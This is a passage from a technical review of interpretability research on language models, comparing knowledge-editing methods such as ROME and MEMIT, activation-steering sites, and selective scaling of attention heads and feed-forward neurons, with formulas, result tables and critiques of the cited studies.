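| Editing selected "knowledge neurons" | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Unrestricted fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but spread it to other subjects. Limiting how much each weight could change protected those subjects, but the new fact then often failed to carry over to other wordings. ROME did well on all three tests while changing the same type of matrix, so the form of the change matters. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Meng and colleagues fine-tuned layers 0 and 1, which worked best for those methods, but applied ROME at layer 18.

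The scores also miss some damage. Fifteen volunteers rated text from ROME-edited models as more consistent with the new fact than text from models with limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The automatic measure of fluency didn't detect this difference.

### Editing attention weights instead

If attention only carries a recalled fact to the end of the prompt, changing its weights should affect particular wordings more than the fact itself. Meng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the query, key and value matrices of all heads in layer 33, near the peak of attention's effect in their tracing experiment. They limited each weight's change to 0.001.

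Both this method and ROME made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome on the original prompt. When asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the model with edited attention called it a symbol of France, while the ROME-edited model called it the symbol of Rome. When asked what stood across from the tower, the model with edited attention answered with the Eiffel Tower itself, while the ROME-edited model answered with St Peter's Basilica.

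These results fit the proposed division of labour, but they don't isolate the effect of where the edit was made. The attention test used limited fine-tuning, which also generalised poorly when Meng and colleagues applied it to a feed-forward matrix. The two edits differed in layer and in how they chose the new weights. A fairer test would apply a rank-one edit to an attention matrix. The derivation doesn't rule this out, since Meng and colleagues note that any linear operation can serve as a key-value store, but they didn't try it.

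### Tracing doesn't predict where an edit will work

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact with ROME at nine layers, one at a time, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. With $p$ for the probability of the new answer, they scored an edit as

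$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, such as in layers 16 to 20, but edits in the usual layers still changed them.

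This result may arise partly because edit scores varied too little for tracing to explain much. The scores averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation explained by the choice of layer must lie between the last layer and the others. But Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion for other editing methods, success measures, models and datasets, so a ceiling on the scores is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

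They also designed four other editing tasks to bring the two measurements closer together. The two were most clearly related when the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise on the subject, which closely imitates causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing agree on average over many facts. Edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best around layer 18, close to the average tracing peak. The averages could agree even if tracing a particular fact doesn't predict which layer is best for editing it, if the middle layers are good places to edit in general.

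The algebra suggests why an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact. At the subject's last token, a ROME edit has the same immediate effect as adding $v_* - W k_*$ to the residual stream after that layer. The edit needs a key that identifies the subject and later layers that can use the added vector, but it doesn't have to find and erase the old fact, which may remain elsewhere in the model. Successful editing is therefore limited evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. Hase and colleagues compared feed-forward layers only with each other, so their result doesn't show that attention matrices would be equally good places to edit.

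### Removing the weaker parts of a matrix

LASER, which Sharma, Ash and Misra introduced in *The Truth Is in There* in 2023, removes structure from a matrix instead of adding a term to it. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms ordered by strength:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, p_i\, q_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

LASER keeps the strongest terms and deletes the rest. On CounterFact questions, reducing GPT-J's attention matrices this way generally had little effect. Reducing its feed-forward matrices hurt performance in the early layers but improved accuracy in the later ones.

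This supports the idea that late feed-forward matrices contain parts that interfere with correct answers, which uniform amplification would strengthen along with the useful parts. It doesn't show the effect of multiplying the whole output by a constant below 1, because that would also weaken the strongest terms.

### When the old answer returns

An edit can also appear to work but fail when the prompt changes. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In one example, an edited Llama3-8B model names the new president of the United States when asked directly, but names Joe Biden if the prompt first asks whether Biden is the president.

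Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, a repetition of it, and a question containing it. With the Wikipedia prefix, the old answer returned in 55% of ROME edits, 70% of PMET edits and 73% of AlphaEdit edits, although all three methods scored about 95% or higher on the ordinary prompts. These rates don't apply to edits in general, because they built the dataset from cases in which a prefix had already brought back the old answer after editing with ROME or one of two other methods.

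To find the cause, they copied the residual stream from a prompt with a prefix into the same prompt without one. Copying it at the final token in late layers made the old answer more probable than the new one, but no longer did so after they set the output of certain late attention sublayers to zero. They then kept the prefix and removed individual heads whose outputs favoured the old answer under the logit lens. The table shows average probabilities in per cent for three of the six combinations they tested. MEMIT is a successor to ROME designed to edit many facts at once.

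| Model and editing method | Old answer, before and after removing heads | New answer, before and after removing heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, ROME | 57.2 → 35.6 | 16.5 → 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 57.5 → 32.4 | 12.2 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 55.7 → 40.0 | 14.0 → 21.4 |

The heads contribute, but they can't be the only cause, because the old answer remained more probable in all six combinations. The prefix also weakened the new fact in earlier layers. At the subject's last token, the logit lens gave the new answer a lower probability than it did without the prefix.

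Xie and colleagues conclude that the late heads contain the original knowledge. They decomposed the heads' output matrices into rank-one terms and found a few whose combined output often decoded to the old answer. But all three prefixes put that answer in the prompt, so the heads may be copying it. The decomposition can't rule this out, because the strength of each term depends on the head's current input. A control could use a prefix about an unrelated wrong answer, or one that hints at the old answer without naming it. Either way, after an edit to a feed-forward layer, the model can still reach the old answer in other ways.

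### Many edits to the same matrix

Meng and colleagues designed ROME for one fact at a time. The edit formula shows why repeating it causes trouble. Suppose that a first edit makes the key $k_1$ produce exactly $v_1$, and that a second edit then inserts another fact with key $k_2$. The second edit changes the output for the first key by

$$g_2(k_1)\,(v_2 - \hat{W} k_2),$$

where $\hat{W}$ is the matrix after the first edit and $g_2$ measures the match with the second key. The first fact is unaffected only if this match is zero. With a match of 0.02 and corrections of equal length, 100 later edits would shift the first output by about 0.2 of a correction if their directions were random, and by 2 full corrections if they all pointed the same way.

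To prevent this, AlphaEdit restricts each edit to directions that have almost no effect on the outputs for the keys meant to be preserved. This keeps $g$ in the formula above close to zero for those keys. The restriction can protect other facts, but Xie and colleagues' results show that it doesn't stop the old version of an edited fact from returning.

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025), Gupta and colleagues found that over long sequences of edits, ROME-type methods overfit to the edited facts and make the edited matrix grow disproportionately large. The edited layer then contributes much more to the model's output, which makes the model more likely to output the new facts but damages its other abilities. By limiting both the overfitting and the growth, they made 10,000 successive edits while preserving performance on other tasks. Without such limits,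 a long series of precise edits can amplify a feed-forward layer as a side effect.

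## Steering vectors added at different sites

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, without changing its weights. As shown earlier, adding a fixed vector to a sublayer's output is the same as adding it to the stream just after that sublayer, so it should not matter which of those two sites is used. Yet two studies from March 2026 recommend different sites. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al.) favours the stream after the block. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al.) finds that steering there damages the text and that steering three attention heads works better. Most of the disagreement is about which vector to add.

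### The argument for the stream after the block

Adila and colleagues take full fine-tuning as the standard and ask where an added vector could reproduce its effect. They begin with a gated feed-forward layer. Let $x$ be its normalised input, and let $g = W_g x$ and $u = W_u x$ be the two sets of numbers that it multiplies together. The neuron activations are $n = \phi(g) \odot u$ and the output is $m = W_d n$. For small changes,

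$$\Delta m \approx (\Delta W_d)\, n + W_d\, \Delta n, \qquad \Delta n \approx (\phi'(g) \odot u) \odot \Delta g + \phi(g) \odot \Delta u.$$

Fine-tuning gives $\Delta g = (\Delta W_g)x$ and $\Delta u = (\Delta W_u)x$. Steering the layer's input gives $\Delta g = W_g \Delta x$ and $\Delta u = W_u \Delta x$, which can partly imitate the fine-tuned changes. But steering the input leaves $W_d$ unchanged, so it has no counterpart to the term $(\Delta W_d)n$. A vector added to the layer's output can supply that term directly. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering after the feed-forward layer can imitate weight changes that steering before it can't.

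This is true of simple steering rules but not of steering in general. $W_d$ usually has several times as many columns as rows, so combinations of its columns can reach every direction in the stream. For any one token, some change to the input will usually have the required effect. But the match has to hold for every token, as Adila and Cooper point out in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, a less formal account of the same work. The comparison also counts only the feed-forward layer's response, whereas a vector added to the attention output, their usual example of steering before that layer, stays in the stream as well.

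In a small Llama model answering Winogrande questions, the feed-forward output was on average 40 to 70% as long as the block's whole output, depending on the layer. Adila and colleagues infer that steering the feed-forward output covers at most 70% of what fine-tuning changes, and so argue for steering the residual stream instead. The inference doesn't follow, because a vector's length relative to a sum is not its share of that sum. Perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4, for example, add up to one of length 5, so they are 60% and 80% as long as their sum. The length of the feed-forward output also doesn't limit what one can add to it. Adila and colleagues accept in an appendix that a freely chosen vector has the same effect whether it is added before or after the feed-forward output joins the stream.

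If a feed-forward output is 40 to 70% as long as the block's output, as measured, uniformly scaling it by 5 adds a vector 1.6 to 2.8 times as long as the block's output. In the simple model of stream growth used earlier, one update was only about a seventh as long as the stream, so scaling a feed-forward output may be a far larger change than that model suggests, at least in small models.

### What an adapter can compute at each site

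The two sites differ when the added vector depends on the current activation. Adila and colleagues call the rule that produces the vector an adapter. A linear adapter at the feed-forward output adds $A_p m$, and one after the block adds $A h'$. If a feed-forward layer always outputs zero, its adapter adds zero too (or a constant, if it has a bias term), but an adapter after the block can still respond to what attention and earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

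The opposite case also arises, because an adapter after the block receives only the sum of the contributions and may be unable to separate them. Theorem 3.1 measures how much this matters. Let the columns of $X$ be the feed-forward outputs for a set of tokens, and let $Y$ hold the rest of the stream. The smallest possible error in copying $A_p X$ with an adapter after the block is

$$\min_A \frac{\lVert A(X+Y) - A_p X\rVert^2}{\lVert A_p X\rVert^2} = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}\, \sin^2\theta_i,$$

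where the $\sigma_i$ are the strengths of the patterns in $A_p X$ across tokens, and the angles $\theta_i$ measure how far those patterns are from anything that a linear rule could read from $X+Y$. In words, the copy is good if the block outputs vary from token to token in much the same way as the vectors to be copied.

For example, a stream might have a single coordinate and two tokens whose feed-forward outputs are 1 and 2. If the rest of the stream is 2 and 4, the block outputs are 3 and 6, and multiplying them by a third recovers the feed-forward outputs exactly. If the rest is 2 and 1, both block outputs are 3. The best multiplier then gives 1.5 for each token, and the squared error is 10% of the sum of the squared feed-forward outputs.

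Adila and colleagues expect the error to be small when the rest of the stream is small compared with the feed-forward output. Their measurement suggests it often isn't small. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an adapter after the block can do everything that one on the feed-forward output can, and Adila and Cooper say so.

Uniform scaling is the simplest linear adapter, with $A$ equal to $(\alpha - 1)$ times the identity matrix. Adila and colleagues prove that any linear adapter after the block applies the same transformation to the incoming stream and the feed-forward output, whereas changing the feed-forward layer's output weights changes only the feed-forward output. They therefore also trained both together, forcing them to write in perpendicular directions. The combination was best or joint best in five of nine tests, but never by more than 0.6 points.

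### How close the adapters came to fine-tuning

The main experiment placed a linear adapter after every block. Each adapter reduces the stream to eight numbers, maps them back to a full-length vector and adds the result. Adila and colleagues compared it with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, and with ReFT, which also learns low-rank changes to activations. They averaged accuracy over six tests of common sense, mathematics and nested-list calculation. The table gives the difference from full fine-tuning in points for three of the four models:

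| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Adapter after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 |

The adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. LoRA trained about ten times as many parameters as the adapters. This is good evidence that steering the stream after the block is sufficient, but weaker evidence that it is the best place to steer.

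The advantage over ReFT would support the choice of site only if ReFT steered at a different site. Adila and Cooper describe ReFT as acting on the feed-forward output, but the later paper describes it as acting on the residual stream. If the later paper is right, the two methods share a site and the advantage has another cause. One possible cause is that Adila and colleagues applied ReFT only at the last token of the prompt or at a few selected positions, while their own adapters appear to act on every token. ReFT did worst on the nested-list problems, where the relevant information is spread over a long prompt. In a separate test on following instructions, ReFT won 10.96% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo and the linear adapter, with the same number of parameters, won 11.00%, a difference well within the standard errors of about half a percentage point.

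Adila and colleagues also compared interventions with even fewer parameters. LoFiT learns a vector for each attention head, and they applied it to all heads. The attention output matrix turns each layer's head vectors into one fixed vector in the residual stream, so LoFiT in effect adds a fixed vector between the attention and feed-forward sublayers. Their own smallest variant adds a fixed vector one sublayer later. On Winogrande with Llama-3.1-8B, LoFiT scored 48.7 and the variant scored 86.6. Guessing gives about 50, so LoFiT had learned nothing useful. Because the two interventions are so similar, a training failure seems more likely than a difference this large in what they can express. On Qwen3-4B, LoFiT was slightly ahead on average.

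The comparison doesn't include a run that applies the same adapter to the feed-forward output at the same tokens. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't separate the effect of the site from the effect of steering at every layer.

### Five sites for changing a persona

Izawa and colleagues had the narrower aim of strengthening or weakening one trait without spoiling the text. They used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist character. To find a vector for a trait, they ran the model with system prompts that asked for the trait and with others that discouraged it, then subtracted the average activation under the second set of prompts from the average under the first. The result is called a difference-in-means vector and needs no training.

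They added a multiple of the vector at every response token, at one of five sites in the same layer:

1. the stream after the feed-forward layer
2. the stream after attention
3. the attention output
4. three selected heads
5. those three heads and others whose vectors point the opposite way

Heads were chosen by the dot product of each head's contribution with the vector for the whole attention output. The same three heads in layer 20 of Qwen and the same three in layer 14 of Llama scored highest for nearly every persona (hallucination in Qwen used heads in layer 19). When Qwen was told in the system prompt to show a trait, setting the highest-scoring heads in three layers to zero sharply reduced that trait, but removing random heads did not.

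A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Strong steering usually raises the first and lowers the second, so Izawa and colleagues compared the best trade-offs at each site. Let $t(c)$ be the highest trait score that a site reached with a coherence of at least $c$. The site's final score is

$$\frac{1}{c_{\max} - 80}\int_{80}^{c_{\max}} t(c)\, dc,$$

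where $c_{\max}$ is the highest coherence that every site reached. Suppose that $c_{\max}$ is 90 and that a site's best trait score is 60 for minimum coherence levels from 80 to 85 and 30 from 85 to 90. Its final score is 45. In the suppression tests, a higher score means a weaker trait.

The three heads did best in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. These are the scores for three of the conditions:

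| Site | Qwen, more humour | Llama, less humour | Llama, more hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after feed-forward | 17.8 | 40.7 | 26.4 |
| Stream after attention | 29.6 | 94.0 | 56.3 |
| Attention output | 28.9 | 89.1 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 100.0 | 38.5 |
| Three heads and opposing heads | 41.1 | 88.7 | 25.9 |

The third column is one of the exceptions. When Izawa and colleagues strengthened the evil, sycophantic or hallucinating persona in Llama, steering the residual stream after attention worked best, followed by steering the three heads.

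Some features of the design favour the heads. Izawa and colleagues chose the layer for each model by steering sublayer outputs, then used that layer for all five sites. In Llama this was layer 14, although their own earlier tests of stream steering used layer 16, which previous work had recommended. The grid of steering strengths may also matter. With the same spacing, a longer vector has fewer settings at which the text is still coherent, and missing settings can only lower a site's score. Three people agreed with the automatic coherence ratings in 91.7% of comparisons, but each comparison paired a response rated above 80 with one rated between 10 and 30, so this doesn't test whether the ratings are reliable near the cut-off of 80.

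### One place, several vectors

Izawa and colleagues present their study as being about where to steer. But the attention output and the stream after attention are the same place for an added vector, so those two conditions differ only in the vector. Write $f(\cdot)$ for the difference in means of an activation. Because averages add, the vector for the stream after attention is

$$f(h + a) = f(h) + f(a),$$

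provided that it comes from the stream before normalisation. It is the attention vector plus whatever separated the two sets of prompts before this layer.

A fixed vector added to a head's output likewise passes through that head's part of the output matrix and becomes a fixed vector in the stream. Neither Qwen2.5 nor Llama 3.1 has a second norm that would change this vector. Four of the five conditions therefore add a fixed vector at the same point, between the two sublayers of one layer. The head condition performs best, and its vector omits the contributions of the other heads and of the earlier layers.

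This changes the explanation for the damage. Izawa and colleagues suggest that steering the stream amplifies noise already present there. Multiplying the stream would do that, but adding a fixed vector leaves the existing contents as they are. The unwanted material has to be in the vector. Suppose that the first coordinate below is the trait and the second is an unrelated difference between the two sets of prompts:

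| Vector from | Value | Strength needed to shift the trait by 5 | Unrelated shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Whole attention output | (2.5, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| Stream after attention | (3.5, 5) | 1.43 | 7.1 |

The residual-stream vector needs the lowest strength because it is the longest, but it causes the largest side effect. The ranking could reverse with other numbers. If earlier layers contribute mostly to the trait, leaving out their contributions makes the vector worse, which might explain the exceptions in Llama.

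Only the condition that steers the stream after the feed-forward layer adds its vector at a different point. It did much worse than steering the stream after attention at suppressing humour in Llama, although the two points are only one sublayer apart. Its vector includes an extra term, $f(m)$, from the feed-forward layer. Izawa and colleagues found that adding the feed-forward layer's own vector barely changed the traits, so this term may mostly add side effects. Another possible explanation is that a vector added after the feed-forward layer can't affect that layer's output. Adding the stream-after-attention vector at the later point could separate the two explanations.

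Once a steering vector is in the residual stream, its effect depends on the layers that follow. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found in three models that the vector acts mainly through attention's value path. Freezing all attention scores removed only 8.83% of the steering effect on average.

### Why the recommendations differ

Adila and colleagues wanted to reproduce the effects of fine-tuning, which vary with the input and occur at many layers. An adapter that receives the whole residual stream has more information for this than one that receives a single sublayer's output. Izawa and colleagues wanted the same shift of style in every response, which a constant vector can produce. The main problem there is keeping unrelated differences out of the vector.

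How the vector is obtained also matters. Training adjusts a vector to reduce errors on the task, so it can remove harmful components. Averaging keeps everything that distinguished the two sets of prompts, without any such correction. Selecting a few heads is one way to remove harmful components from an averaged vector, and a trained vector should need this less.

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*. They looked for the best attention heads to steer in three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters. The three tasks were to make the model answer in verse instead of prose, be less sycophantic, and decline requests. In the verse task, they patched one head's output at a time from the verse prompt into the prose prompt and measured how much more likely the verse answer became relative to the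 prose answer. They then steered the heads with the largest effects.

A response counted as a success only if a judging model gave it full marks for the intended change, for relevance and for fluency. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues averaged the success rate over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, and then over models, tasks and steering methods:

| How they chose the heads | Average success |
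|---|---|
| Replacing each head's output | 0.40 |
| A faster, gradient-based estimate of the same effect | 0.40 |
| Classifiers trained on each head's output | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Setting each head's output to zero | 0.26 |

These averages include many poor settings. With the best settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in all but one combination of model and task. Choosing heads by the effect of deleting them (last row) worked no better than choosing at random. This is relevant to the removal studies described earlier, because a head that is important to the model's output is evidently not always a good one to steer.

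The benefit of choosing heads by their causal effect depended on the type of intervention. With difference-in-means vectors, at least one of the three causal methods significantly beat the alternative in 94% of comparisons. The figure was 78% for overwriting head outputs with an average and 44% for ReFT, which learns its change through training. This pattern would be expected if training partly replaces the selection that averaged vectors need. But the criterion is generous, because only one of the three methods has to win.

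Selecting heads isn't always necessary, even for averaged vectors. On some tasks, steering every head worked as well as steering the chosen ones, and in one case steering a random 3% of heads reduced sycophancy every time. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suspect that selection will matter more for subtler changes, or for several changes at once. They didn't compare steering heads with steering the residual stream.

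The two March studies also measured damage differently. Adila and colleagues mainly report accuracy on tests with definite answers. Izawa and colleagues show that such tests can miss a collapse in the quality of free text. In one example, they instructed Qwen to be humorous and also steered the residual stream toward humor. The coherence score for its advice on recycling fell from 78.3 without steering to 45.6 at a strength of 1 and 0.3 at a strength of 2.5, where the text was mostly the word "like". Yet across the strengths they tested, scores on the MMLU exam questions fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas.

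The choice of measure can reverse the ranking. When Izawa and colleagues strengthened the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, steering the stream sometimes harmed MMLU scores and instruction-following less than steering the heads did. Adila and colleagues' adapters may leave free text intact, since training penalises nonsense and their instruction-tuned model wrote about as well as the fully fine-tuned one, but accuracy alone wouldn't establish that the text is intact.

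The loss of coherence may also depend on the model. In the larger Gemma-3-12B, Izawa and colleagues steered the whole attention output until the trait reached its maximum, and coherence didn't drop. They also found suitable heads in several layers instead of one. They didn't repeat the five-site comparison on this model, so the evidence that steering three heads works better than steering the stream comes from two models of similar size.

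### When steering the stream changes nothing

Steering the stream can also have no effect. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model's mistakes in medical triage. They gave 400 patient descriptions to Qwen2.5-7B, of which 144 involved a hazard that needed action. The model flagged 65 hazards and missed 79. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, so the stream contained the relevant information.

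One of their interventions used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a combination of many features. They trained it on the residual stream at layer 14 and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They then set the 20 most relevant features to their average level in correctly flagged cases and converted the result back into a stream vector. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and disrupted none of the 65 correct detections. Doubling the level had no effect, nor did changing random features.

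Basu and colleagues propose that later layers compensated for the change. Compensation occurs in other experiments, as described earlier, but it is seldom complete. An effect of exactly zero is surprising because an autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect and should alter at least some answers even when the features are random. A change too small to matter, or a software fault, would give the same result. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring how far the intervention moved the stream at layer 14 and how much of that shift remained in later layers.

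Other vectors did work in the same model. At layer 23, Basu and colleagues computed the difference between the average residual stream in flagged and missed cases, rescaled it to length 1, and added multiples of it at the last token. At a strength of 1, this corrected 5 missed hazards and disrupted 5 correct detections, about the same effect as a random direction. At a strength of 10, it corrected 19 and disrupted 4. The weak result at low strength is unsurprising because the model's stream has 3,584 entries. If their typical size were 1, the stream's length would be about 60, and adding a vector of length 1 would barely change its direction.

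The failure therefore applies to one combination of layer, vector and strength, not to stream steering in general. It also isn't evidence that steering the sublayers works better, because Basu and colleagues didn't steer them separately. The successes are hard to interpret too, because a program classified the answers by searching for keywords. A refined version of that program raised the unsteered model's detections from 65 to about 105, which suggests the model had already flagged around half of the "missed" hazards in words the first version didn't recognise.

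## Scaling selected heads and neurons instead of whole sublayers

Amplifying the sublayers may work badly because they are poor places to intervene, or because Yuan and colleagues applied one multiplier to everything in them. Several methods improve answers by multiplying only chosen attention heads or feed-forward neurons, which is strong evidence that the sublayers are not poor places to intervene. Two methods also succeed with a uniform multiplier on whole sublayer outputs, as long as they choose which layers and tokens to scale.

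For a feed-forward layer, selective scaling gives each neuron its own multiplier:

$$m' = \sum_u \alpha_u n_u w_u.$$

Multiplying all of a sublayer's heads or neurons by the same positive number changes only the output's length, but multiplying them by different numbers can also change its direction. In the three-neuron example, where the output (1, 2) favoured the remembered answer, multiplying only neuron 2 by 3 gives (3, 2), which favours the prompt's answer.

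### Strengthening a few neurons

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IRCAN*, looked for feed-forward neurons that help a model use its prompt. They recorded each neuron's activation without the context, $v_q$, and with it, $v_c$. They then ran the model with the context, moved the neuron's activation from $v_q$ to $v_c$ in 20 steps, and added up the gradients of the correct answer's probability $P$. This approximates the integral

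$$\mathrm{Attr} = (v_c - v_q)\int_0^1 P'\big(v_q + t\,(v_c - v_q)\big)\, dt.$$

If only one neuron's activation changes, as the formula implies, the integral equals $P(v_c) - P(v_q)$. This is how much the answer's probability would fall if one patched the neuron's no-context activation into the run with context. The selection step therefore amounts to activation patching on single neurons.

For each example, Shi and colleagues listed up to 20 neurons with the highest scores. From the whole model, they then picked the 1 to 16 neurons that appeared on the most lists and multiplied their weights by a factor between 2 and 20. They tuned the number of neurons and the factor on half of each dataset and tested the result on the other half.

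Their clearest success was on MemoTrap, which asks a model to end a well-known proverb with an unusual word. These are the percentages of correct endings for four of the five models:

| Model | Unmodified | Context-aware decoding | IRCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 23.2 | 24.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama2-7B | 24.5 | 44.6 | 56.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 20.3 | 39.7 | 47.8 |
| Llama2-13B | 27.1 | 39.2 | 52.2 |

Strengthening the same number of random neurons barely changed accuracy, so the gains depend on which neurons are chosen. They also depend on the scaling factor. With 14 neurons strengthened in Llama2-7B, accuracy rose up to a factor of 7 and then declined.

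IRCAN, a baseline in the CaLE experiment, raised Llama2-7B's score on CounterFact by nearly 17 points. Multiplying a whole feed-forward output in the same model on the same dataset had brought little or no gain. Feed-forward layers can therefore be good places to amplify. The comparison doesn't show whether scaling all neurons equally explains the difference, because IRCAN can also change neurons in several layers at once and uses labelled data to choose them.

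The method can also move activations in the wrong direction, a flaw that better selection rules could avoid. The score measures the effect of changing an activation from one value to another, but a multiplier changes it relative to zero. Suppose the context lowers a neuron's activation from 3 to 1, and the lower value favours the correct answer. The neuron gets a high score, but multiplying its activation by 7 raises it from 1 to 7. Tuning the number of neurons on held-out data may limit the damage.

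### Removing components that push the same way on every input

A model that classifies text from a few examples in the prompt often favours one label whatever the text says. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, traced part of this bias to particular attention heads and feed-forward value vectors. They applied the logit lens to each one and flagged it as biased if it met three conditions:

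1. It adds substantially to the scores of the labels.
2. It favours some labels over others.
3. Its contribution hardly varies between inputs.

Their printed formula for the second condition sums deviations from a mean, which always gives zero, so they presumably used absolute deviations. They set the flagged components to zero. To choose the thresholds, they tried many combinations and kept the one that made the average label scores most even.

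Two heads in layer 16 of Llama2-7B illustrate the problem with a single multiplier. Zhou and colleagues gave the model one positive and one negative film review as examples and asked it to classify a third. Head 29 attended mostly to whichever example came last. Head 19 tended to attend to the example with the correct label, and choosing the label that head favored would have classified 35 of 40 reviews correctly. Multiplying the layer's whole attention output would strengthen both heads, much as it would strengthen both memory heads and context heads.

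Removing the biased components raised Llama2-7B's average accuracy across 12 datasets from 67.1% to 70.5%. Removing only the heads gave 69.7%, and removing only the feed-forward vectors gave 68.4%. Nearly half of the feed-forward gain came from one sentiment dataset. The best of three methods that adjust only the output probabilities reached 68.7%.

This kind of removal is close to steering with a fixed vector. If a neuron's activation is nearly constant, setting it to zero subtracts almost the same vector from the residual stream on every input. UniBias therefore shows that removing some contributions helps, but it provides little evidence about whether strengthening the others would.

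### Scaling whole sublayers at chosen layers and tokens

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024) studies answers that contradict or go beyond an accurate retrieved document. Its method for reducing these errors, Add Attention Reduce FFN (AARF), scales selected attention heads up and whole feed-forward outputs down.

It strengthens copying heads, whose value and output matrices tend to raise the score of the token they attend to. To measure how well a head's information is retained in the answer, Sun and colleagues compare the final-layer vector of the token being generated with those of the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention from that head. In Llama2-7B-Chat, 1,006 of 1,024 heads scored higher on this measure, on average, for truthful answers than for unfaithful ones. Further analysis suggested that the heads usually attended to the right text but the model lost the information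 later.

For each feed-forward layer, Sun and colleagues apply the logit lens to the residual stream just before and just after the layer and measure how much the two predictions differ. Late layers changed the prediction more in unfaithful answers, which they interpret as the layers adding too much stored knowledge to the stream. The measure can't establish this by itself, because a layer that turns information from the prompt into a prediction would also score highly.

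AARF combines the two measures into a risk score for each token the model generates. If the score is above a threshold, AARF multiplies the copying heads' outputs by a constant above 1 and the selected feed-forward outputs by a constant between 0 and 1. GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs and judged that the method reduced unfaithful statements, though Sun and colleagues say it did so only "to a certain extent". Because AARF changes both kinds of component at once, this result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the feed-forward layers.

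AARF is a counterexample to the rule that one must select heads or neurons within a sublayer. It selects only layers and tokens, and multiplies every neuron in a chosen feed-forward layer by the same number. This reduces some updates directly, which is consistent with the algebra of stream amplification, where the relative weight of all later updates falls.

Sun and colleagues also amplified feed-forward outputs to test their explanation. Amplifying the late feed-forward layers associated with errors changed the model's loss on truthful answers significantly more than amplifying other feed-forward layers. This is further evidence that scaling a whole feed-forward output affects the model, and that the effect varies by layer.

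Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, went further and learned the multipliers. They assigned one number $a$ to each combination of layer, token position and site, and replaced the activation $x$ there with

$$x' = (1 + \beta a)\, x.$$

Setting β to 1 should make the model prefer the correct answer, and setting it to −1 should make it prefer a given wrong one. Training rewards both outcomes and penalises changes to the overall next-token distribution. It also penalises large values of $a$, which pushes most of them towards zero, where they have no effect.

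In GPT-2 small, Stoehr and colleagues trained multipliers for the attention and feed-forward outputs on two tasks. In one, the model names a capital after reading a false statement about it. In the other, it identifies which of two named people receives an object. The multipliers did about as well as learned steering vectors at changing the answer without disturbing other tokens. The steering vectors did better on the training prompts but lost much of that advantage on new ones, probably because they have many more parameters. For a 19-token prompt and one site per layer in GPT-2 XL, there are 912 multipliers, while the steering vectors have 1,459,200 parameters.

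Each of these multipliers applies to an entire sublayer output, including all its heads or neurons. Unlike the scaling in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the multipliers can vary by layer and token, and can weaken or reverse an output as well as strengthen it. If attention supports the right answer at one token and the wrong answer at another, a common multiplier strengthens both outputs, while separate multipliers can strengthen the first and weaken the second. If Yuan and colleagues used the same factor at every token, some of the failure of uniform scaling may therefore come from that choice and not from mixing heads or neurons.

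### How many components to scale, and how strongly

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, selected and scaled much smaller units, the individual numbers (dimensions) in a head's output or a feed-forward output. A head in Llama2-7B-Chat has 128 of these dimensions. Each multiplies one column of the output matrix, so it contributes a fixed direction to the residual stream.

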